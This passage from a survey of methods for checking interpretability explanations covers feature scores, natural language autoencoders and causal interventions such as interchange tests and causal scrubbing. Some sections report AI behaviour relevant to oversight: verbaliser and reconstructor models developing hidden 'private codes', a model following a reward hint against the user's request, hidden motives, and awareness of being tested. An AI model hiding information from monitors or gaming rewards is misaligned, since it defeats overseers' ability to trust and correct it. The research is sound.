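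Fixing the KL divergence limits how far the predictions move, but doesn't guarantee that the activations inside the network stay normal. It also hides how much the feature matters, because the test amplifies even a feature with almost no influence at its usual strength until it reaches the target. A pass then shows that the description fits what the feature does when amplified enough, but not that the feature shapes the model's ordinary output. Comparing the steering value with the largest value the feature reaches on real text would at least show how artificial the test is.

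The "school" example also shows that a feature can affect the output through other features. Arad and colleagues note that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers presumably responded to the amplified feature as they would to that word, and produced the usual continuation. "Promotes the word 'school'" would therefore describe the feature poorly, even though it fits the steered text. Vocabulary projection avoids this confusion because it ignores the later layers, but for the same reason it misses effects that depend on them. Tests that replace several parts of a network together can separate the routes by which a feature affects the output better than steering one feature can.

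A feature may also affect the output only in some contexts. One that makes the model refuse dangerous requests has no request to act on after the prompt "I think", and the feature for trade wars may do little in a text about gardening. The intervention score and DAFI both steer in contexts that activate the feature, so they are more likely to detect these effects. But if every prompt is about business, the continuations will be too, and a judge might wrongly attribute that topic to the feature. The intervention score reduces this risk by comparing steered and unsteered continuations of the same prompt.

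Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output test is fairly noisy and doesn't distinguish promoting a concept from suppressing it. Their output-based descriptions also rely on lists of tokens, which help little with a feature that tracks something like position in the text.

### What each score rejects

Two hypothetical features show how the tests can give conflicting results for true descriptions. One is active on every passage about rain, but no later layer uses it. The other raises the probability of colour words and is active wherever a colour is likely to come next, as in "She painted the door" or "His eyes were". Suppose a detection judge looking for colours accepts 30 of 100 passages that activate the colour feature, and wrongly accepts 10 of 100 that don't.

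| Test | "Text about rain" | "Promotes colour words" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (balanced accuracy) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Output test with two distractors (chance of passing) | 0.33 | Close to 1 |

Both descriptions are true, but each scores badly when tested on something it doesn't describe. If the explainer had instead written "makes the model write about rain", this false description might well have passed the detection test, and only the output test would have shown that it was false. An explainer should therefore have to state separately when a feature is active and what it does, so that a verifier can test each claim with the right score.

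Real features come close to these extremes. Arad and colleagues scored features using tokens instead of written descriptions. Their input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction favours. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those 20 tokens. The "primary" feature, in layer 8, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically 0. A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

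The same pattern appeared in 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, leaving out features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

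Scoring descriptions only by detection and fuzzing can discourage explainers from looking for effects on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents*, examined 50 Gemma 2 features by hand and judged that 7 were about the next token, though the standard pipeline had described them by their inputs. For one of these, a human expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. That description scored 55 percent on detection, while the pipeline's scored 85.5 percent. The paper's agent had a steering tool that could have identified such features, but it rarely used the tool because the findings didn't raise its scores.

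### How far the two sides agree

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. The two scores belonged to different descriptions, one written from activating passages and one from effects, so the correlation doesn't mean that a description good at one test tends to be bad at the other. It does suggest that some features are hard to describe by their inputs but easy to describe by their outputs. For example, one feature promotes words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6.

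Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests. They judged 41 percent of the pairs similar. In 23 percent, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23 percent, the two had to be combined to make sense. The remaining 13 percent had no clear relation. Their blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives an example of a feature that needs both descriptions. It is active on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year", as in "election year".

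Liu and colleagues found even less agreement in September 2026. Of 215 Gemma 2 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, only 29.3 percent had the same core meaning at input and output. Another 63.7 percent had different but related meanings. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7 percent had no established connection between the two meanings. One of these features responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

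The shares depend on how strictly "the same" is defined. One feature responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes". Liu and colleagues counted its input and effect as related, but a more lenient reader might count them as the same. Even so, for many of these features a good description of the input would give a reader only a rough idea of the effect. DAFI also writes a sentence connecting the input to the effect, for example that mentions of tourism evoke particular destinations, and a language model grades the connection from 1 to 5. In a sample of 40 features, those grades correlated at about 0.8 with two researchers' ratings. But the grade reflects only whether the connection makes sense given the evidence, and the procedure includes no separate experiment that could prove a plausible connection wrong.

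## Rebuilding the activation from the explanation

Input and output scores apply to one feature at a time, but a model usually has many features active at once. A reconstruction test covers the whole activation at a single token. One language model describes the activation in words, a second tries to rebuild it from those words alone, and the score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

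*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a system of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the audits it runs before releasing a model.

### From numbers to text and back

An NLA adds two modified copies of the target model, which itself stays unchanged. The first, the verbaliser, explains the activation in four or five short passages. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's embedding. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the verbaliser's text and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

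Let $h$ be the original activation, scaled to length 1, $\hat{h}$ the reconstructor's guess and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

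The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the original activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those with the smallest reconstruction errors. The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers that went straight into this training began writing garbled text while their FVE rose.

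Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and guesses what a language model might be processing at each cutoff. The verbaliser and the reconstructor first train on these guesses paired with the target model's real activations, which typically brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

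Here the explainer and the model that checks it adapt to each other throughout training, so they could come to use words in ways that no human reader does. In detection and fuzzing, the judge is normally an existing model that has never trained with the explainer.

### Anthropic's own checks

If the phrasing or layout of the verbaliser's text carried hidden information, rewriting the text should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening a text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, as did removing its contradictions, but both edits also remove content.

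The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the individual claims about the input passage and judge whether each was true. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. For example, the verbaliser correctly identified a passage as being about Korean historical records, but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right topic increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These were noisy averages, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

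When the researchers ran the verbaliser on each of the last ten tokens of a passage, claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. But a systematic mistake would also recur, since the same verbaliser wrote all ten texts, so repetition doesn't independently confirm a claim.

The researchers also edited the texts to change what the target model did. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the target model's activation:

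$$\Delta=\hat{h}_{\text{edited}}-\hat{h}_{\text{original}},\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

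Steering with a text that repeatedly mentions mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

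These experiments show that some words in the texts correspond to activations that affect the output, but not that a typical claim in the texts is true.

### False texts that reconstruct well

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split the texts into single claims and had a language model check each one against the source passage. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the passage contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. The texts were still informative, because a language model that saw only the text could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

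One passage said that the real name of the singer Jonn Hart is Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's text about it offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two resemble "Grizzell", which may be why such inventions help the reconstructor. (Not every unsupported claim is an error about the model. A guess about what comes next has no support in the passage, but could still match what the model expects.)

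Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Both rose over the same training runs, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. Neither group found that the texts become more truthful as FVE rises.

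An August 2026 experiment tested more directly how little the score depends on truth. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the warm start. The control learned from Claude's ordinary guesses, while the other NLA learned from statements that Claude was told to make related to the passage but entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged how well the claims fitted the passages, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

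| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The NLA that started on falsehoods almost matched the control's score, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6 percent of the control's claims were plausible by the end, down from 21 percent after the warm start. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had about 64 percent of its thematic claims and 24 percent of its specific details judged plausible, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The models and judges differed, so this comparison is rough.

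Part of the explanation is that Claude's false statements almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly. An NLA whose warm start included only the final paragraph of each text, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements also varied with the passage, so the reconstructor may have learned to decode them. In a related test, the researchers ended every warm-start text with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. It was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor tell them apart, as a falsehood that varies with the activation can.

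The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that when the activation and the guess both have length 1, the smallest expected error the reconstructor can achieve from a text $z$ is

$$2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|_2$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that could have led to that text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the best possible error is 2. A text that truthfully says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero, and the error is still 2.

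The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the explanation "east or west" now helps, because it rules out north. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward false wording, because its objective is also to predict the activation.

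A higher reconstruction score doesn't reliably make a text more useful, either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B on several auditing tasks. Every measure improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when the book it was reading was written. A short final phase that rewarded true claims about the passage and penalised false ones made the texts considerably more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training made them vague and hedged, because saying little avoids false claims.

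### Flipping one claim at a time

A score for a whole text doesn't reveal which sentences earned it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this by changing one claim to a false alternative, leaving everything else alone, and running the reconstructor again. The score for this audit was

$$\tilde{r}=\frac{\cos(\hat{h},h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the two vectors and the floor is its average for mismatched pairs. Chance is therefore 0 and a perfect reconstruction 1. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if flipping it lowers $\tilde{r}$ by more than a chosen threshold.

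The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction on ordinary web text. But of 1,517 specific claims in its explanations, only 2.1 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2 percent at 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend on the general meaning rather than on particular facts.

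The 2 percent figure is a lower bound because the test can miss grounded claims. In a control where the activation was known to encode the topic, a similar test detected the topic only 28 percent of the time. The test can miss a claim that the explanation repeats, since changing one of three references to French cooking may leave the reconstruction almost unchanged.

Dingeto also fitted probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict a fact directly from the activation. Their accuracy, corrected for chance, was about 6 percent for specific facts and 18 percent for the general meaning. The activation apparently didn't contain most of the details, at least in a form that a linear probe could read. In that case, the verbaliser filled them in, and the reconstructor didn't use them.

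### Private codes

Grounding doesn't guarantee truth either. Suppose a verbaliser writes "mirror" whenever the target model has read about a key, and the reconstructor learns to interpret "mirror" as a key. Reconstruction then works well, and changing "mirror" makes it worse, but anyone reading the text will wrongly believe the target model read about a mirror. Dingeto calls such false wording a private code if it works only between a verbaliser and the reconstructor it trained with.

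To look for such codes, Dingeto built toy stories and market scenes by filling the slots of fixed templates, so the correct value of every slot was known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. One code used a slot that the target model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained its value, and the verbaliser was using its claim about that slot to pass on other information.

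Replacing the reconstructor with an independent one reveals the private codes. Dingeto trained a second reconstructor without the verbaliser's output and repeated the flips with it. In slots with private codes, the grounded share fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. The result held when the independent reconstructor was trained on differently worded sentences.

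Paraphrasing cannot replace this test. It can reveal a code based on unusual phrasing, but it may miss one based on false content. For example, if an explanation uses "mirror" to mean a key, a French translation will still refer to a mirror, and a reconstructor that understands French could still decode it as a key.

It is unclear how common private codes are outside the toy setting. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an outside model reword 60 texts from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2.1 percent of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. About 5 percent of rewordings moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and which ones could not be predicted from the text. This is good evidence against codes that use a peculiar vocabulary,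 but weaker evidence against codes made of false content. Dingeto attributes the ungrounded claims in the released Qwen NLA mainly to details missing from the activation rather than to codes.

### Making the content readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbaliser. During training, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. With $w$ setting how much this matters relative to ordinary next-token prediction, the combined loss is

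$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

In the toy setting, independently fitted probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, while the prediction loss rose by a negligible 0.001 nats. New verbalisers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

The effect was weaker on the pretrained model Pythia-160M, for which Dingeto chose 64 words to keep readable. About 44 percent of the words a new verbaliser listed as being in the passage were there, compared with 6 percent for an ordinary version of the model. A probe was more reliable than the text, distinguishing the verbaliser's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. A person using such a system would therefore treat the text as a list of claims and check them with the probe.

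Developers have to choose the facts in advance, because words outside the chosen set did not become more readable. They also have to keep training for those facts, because readability fades within a few hundred steps of further training. A readable fact need not influence the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the behaviour hardly changed.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

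Two papers from October 2026 argue that the problem is what reconstruction rewards. To rebuild an activation, a text only has to distinguish it from others, which it can do without describing the activation correctly.

Denamganaï tested the difference by comparing reconstructions from the verbaliser's text with reconstructions from alternative texts. The text whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation won. The verbaliser's text won all 320 comparisons against texts about other conversations. It won only 60.2 percent against copies with one claim made false, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", and with 35 conversations the uncertainty range included the 50 percent expected by chance. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, compared with 1.78 degrees for a light rewording that kept every claim.

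The 60.2 percent figure, however, relies on Denamganaï's assumption that the verbaliser's original claims were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model lacked support in the passage or contradicted it. Both versions may therefore have been false in many comparisons, which would push the result towards chance even for a reconstructor that works better with true claims. The tiny effect of changing a claim doesn't depend on the original claims being true.

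Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the argument with a hypothetical text. It links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to identify the activation. The claim about breaking bad news gently describes the activation's role, and the reconstruction score does not show whether that claim is correct. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

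A true explanation of an activation can still omit the activation's role in the computation. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it represents Texas before answering Austin. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from the question to Texas. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both descriptions the same score.

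The main reply is that NLAs are for forming hypotheses, which other methods then have to confirm. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account of the method, the researchers say they read the texts for themes rather than single claims, and try to corroborate findings independently before fully trusting them. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbaliser's texts suggested that the model was treating Russian as the user's first language on thin evidence. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, which would only have wasted their time if the hypothesis had been wrong. They found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

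There is also good evidence that the verbalisers read something from the activations. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They applied each base model's verbaliser unchanged to three such versions of that model, all reading identical text. The verbaliser named the secret word of the version it was applied to at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent, a difference that the text cannot explain. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from NLA texts than from the essay itself. In Anthropic's test on a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with an NLA found the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts,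 compared with under 3 percent for those without one.

Šekrst and Geld accept that NLAs are useful for forming hypotheses, but they argue that independent confirmation is hardest to obtain for the claims that matter most, such as whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that case by comparing tests with ordinary use, steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and making test prompts more realistic. The share of transcripts whose NLA texts mentioned testing generally moved in the expected direction, so some internal state probably tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But that state might represent an artificial-sounding prompt or a benchmark's format instead of a belief about being tested, and the three checks cannot distinguish these possibilities.

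Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report what identifies an activation separately from its supposed role. They would also publish the error rate for claims that can be checked against the passage, and treat it as the minimum error rate to expect for claims that can't. They suggest testing a claim about a role by editing the claim and rebuilding the activation, as in the rhyme experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, researchers can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

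## Testing a claimed mechanism by intervention

A claim about what part of a network does is much easier to test if it predicts exactly what will happen when that part changes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) get such predictions by writing the claimed mechanism as a small algorithm and matching each of its variables to a part of the network.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 0 to 9. An explainer might claim that the network first computes $S=a+b$ and then adds $c$, and that a particular group of activations holds $S$. We can't tell from the network's correct answers whether this claim is true, because a network that computed $b+c$ first would give the same answers.

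### Interchange interventions

The verifier can test the claim by giving the network a value of $S$ from a different input:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations that supposedly hold $S$.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer when $S$ is set to 4 + 5, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

This is an interchange intervention. If the activations hold something other than $a+b$, the output will usually be different:

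| What the activations really hold | Output after this swap | Share of all swaps that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 100% |
| Only $a$ | 9 | 10% |
| The full sum $a+b+c$ | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6.7% |

The wrong claims still pass some swaps because not every swap can distinguish them from a correct claim. For example, if (1, 2, 3) receives its value from (3, 0, 8), the predicted output is 6, the same as if the swap did nothing.

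Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as predicted. If $N_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$ with the value of $S$ taken from $x'$, and $A_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's output after the same change, then over a set $D$ of input pairs

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)=A_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)\big]$$

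The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If they agree for every pair and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it correctly describes the effects of these interventions at a simpler level. The addition network has 1,000 inputs, which form a million ordered pairs, and a computer can test every one. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so the verifier has to test a sample of pairs.

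A network can answer every input correctly and still fail an intervention test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that always correctly determines whether both of its inputs are true. But its output differs from the proposed algorithm's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps of internal values, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25 percent.

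The test is also stricter than a probe. A probe can find information that has no effect on the output, as it does in a network that Geiger and colleagues constructed.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that when a verifier overwrites a neural network's activations, it may be more natural to use only values that arise when the model runs, rather than arbitrary numbers. This is also more practical, because the verifier can set $a+b$ to 9 by copying activations from an input on which $a+b$ equals 9, without knowing how the network encodes that number.

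### Finding the right part of the network

An explainer may have the right algorithm but match its variables to the wrong activations. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that testing the wrong match can miss real causal structure, which would be a failure of completeness. A variable may also be spread over many neurons.

Distributed alignment search adjusts a set of directions in the activations until swapping the network's values along those directions alone changes the output as the claimed algorithm predicts. The search optimises the same behaviour that the test measures, so the final score should come from swaps that were not used in training.

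Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the search to a real version of the addition example. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 1 to 10, and searched each of its 12 layers for the individual numbers, the sums of two numbers and the full sum. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. In the layers between, $a+b$ fitted better than $a+c$ or $b+c$, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to $c$ when it processes $b$. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly, and the model seemed to move gradually from one stage to the next.

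The claim that the network computes $a+b$ first is therefore only partly true of this model. Pîslar and colleagues point out that an IIA of, say, 70 percent is hard to interpret, because the explanation might be mostly right or completely misleading about how the network works.

### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching is the broader technique of replacing a component's output with its value from another input. Researchers use the term loosely, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, suggest keeping it as a general term for interventions on a network's activations. Many patching experiments measure how much the network's output changes, without using an algorithm to predict what the new output should be.

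Suppose the network runs on (4, 5, 3), where the answer is 12, but receives the activations for $S$ from a run on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of 6 minus the logit of 12. A common score, given in the online guide *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{(4,5,3)}}{\mathrm{LD}_{(1,2,3)}-\mathrm{LD}_{(4,5,3)}}$$

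If the difference is 5 on (1, 2, 3) and −5 on (4, 5, 3), and patching raises it from −5 to 3, then patching has recovered 8 of the 10 points between the two inputs, a score of 0.8. The patched activations account for most of the change in the answer, but the score alone doesn't show that they hold a sum.

A component can affect the output through several routes. Path patching separates these routes by changing what one component passes to another while keeping selected other components at their original values. In the addition network, it could show whether the activations for $S$ affect the answer through the part that adds $c$ or through a part the explainer didn't mention.

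To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how well the rest performs. Let $F(M)$ be the performance of the full model, $F(C)$ the performance of the circuit alone, and $K$ any set of parts in the circuit. Three measures are common:

- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full model, so $F(C)\approx F(M)$.
- Circuit completeness requires them to stay alike after losing the same parts, so $F(C\setminus K)\approx F(M\setminus K)$ for every $K$.
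- Minimality requires every part of the circuit to make a difference, at least once certain other parts are gone.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If the addition network keeps a spare copy of $a+b$, a circuit that omits the spare still adds correctly. But if the main copy is removed from both, the full network can still add using the spare, while the circuit fails. Researchers can rarely test completeness in full, because a circuit of 26 attention heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$ of heads to remove.

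*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned criteria of this kind into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. Removing 20 percent of the connections from two other circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model, so those circuits had included many unnecessary connections.

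A circuit that passes all three tests still needs an account of what its parts do. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation studies try to find out whether a model uses a concept, but don't describe how it does so.

### What to put in place of an ablated part

Zero ablation sets a part's activations to 0, mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces them with their values on another input chosen at random. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part.

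The table shows the average squared error of an addition network after separately ablating each of three hypothetical parts. Without ablation, the error is 0.

| Ablated part | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds $a+b$ | 97.5 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Always outputs 5, which a later part subtracts | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds $a+b$, with a spare copy that takes over when it outputs 0 | 0 | 16.5 | 32 |

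Zero ablation would make the part with the constant output look important, even though it carries no information about the numbers. It would also make the part with the spare copy look unimportant, even though the network normally relies on it. Mean ablation avoids both mistakes here, but makes removing $a+b$ look half as harmful as resampling does. That could change the test result if the passing threshold lies between the two estimates.

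*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling over zero and mean ablation. When researchers call a part unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling removes any such information while keeping the part's usual range of values. Zero and mean ablation can give the part a value it never has in normal use, and they remove all its variation, which later parts may depend on.

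When resampling gives several parts values from different inputs, each value is realistic, but the combination may never occur in practice. A low score could then partly reflect the network's response to that unusual combination. A more cautious verifier can search for the replacement values that lower the score the most instead of drawing them at random.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research built a test of complete hypotheses on resampling. An explanation implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given part of the network. If a part holds only $a+b$, for example, its value on (3, 0, 7) should work just as well on (1, 2, 3). Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

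1. Pick a random test input, such as (1, 2, 3).
2. For the part that supposedly holds $S$, pick another input with the same $a+b$, such as (3, 0, 7), and use the part's value from that input.
3. For the part that supposedly holds $c$, use its value from an input with the same $c$, such as (8, 4, 3).
4. For everything else that feeds into the output, use values from an unrelated input, such as (5, 9, 1).
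5. Compute the output from this mixture and compare it with the correct answer for (1, 2, 3), which is 6.

If the explainer also claims to know how the network computes $S$, the procedure repeats these steps for the parts that feed into $S$, and continues back to the input. The verifier then averages the loss over many test inputs. The usual summary is the share of the original performance that survives:

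$$\text{recovered loss}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers to different inputs. For a perfect addition network, the squared error is 0 normally and 49.5 with shuffled answers. If an explainer claims that only $c$ matters, scrubbing draws $a+b$ at random. The error rises to 33, so the recovered loss is (49.5 − 33)/49.5, or 33 percent. The correct hypothesis recovers 100 percent.

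Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers claimed that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When they added details about how the network computes just one of these checks, the score was 88 or 84 percent, depending on the check. When they added both sets of details, it fell to 72 percent. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, and the test of this combined hypothesis mixed values from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

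The researchers also tested the standard two-head account of how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences. A simple version of the account recovered only 35 percent on web text where this mechanism was likely to help. It recovered 86 percent after they let the later head compare three consecutive tokens, allowed information to flow along more routes and treated three earlier heads separately. A standard account can apparently describe a real mechanism but omit most of what makes it work on ordinary text.

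It isn't clear how high a score should be. One of the researchers later admitted not really knowing what these percentages mean, but would have been tempted to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The poor results contributed to Redwood Research's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later. The same researcher suspects that few others adopted the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the test had worked reasonably well on small models, and that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up.

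Unlike interchange interventions, causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. It tests whether the network treats (1, 2) and (3, 0) alike, but never replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 to see whether the answer becomes 12. It also cannot distinguish two variables that always vary together in the test data. For example, if $b$ always equals $a$, a part that holds $2a$ would pass as one that holds $a+b$.

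### Why "everything matters" passes

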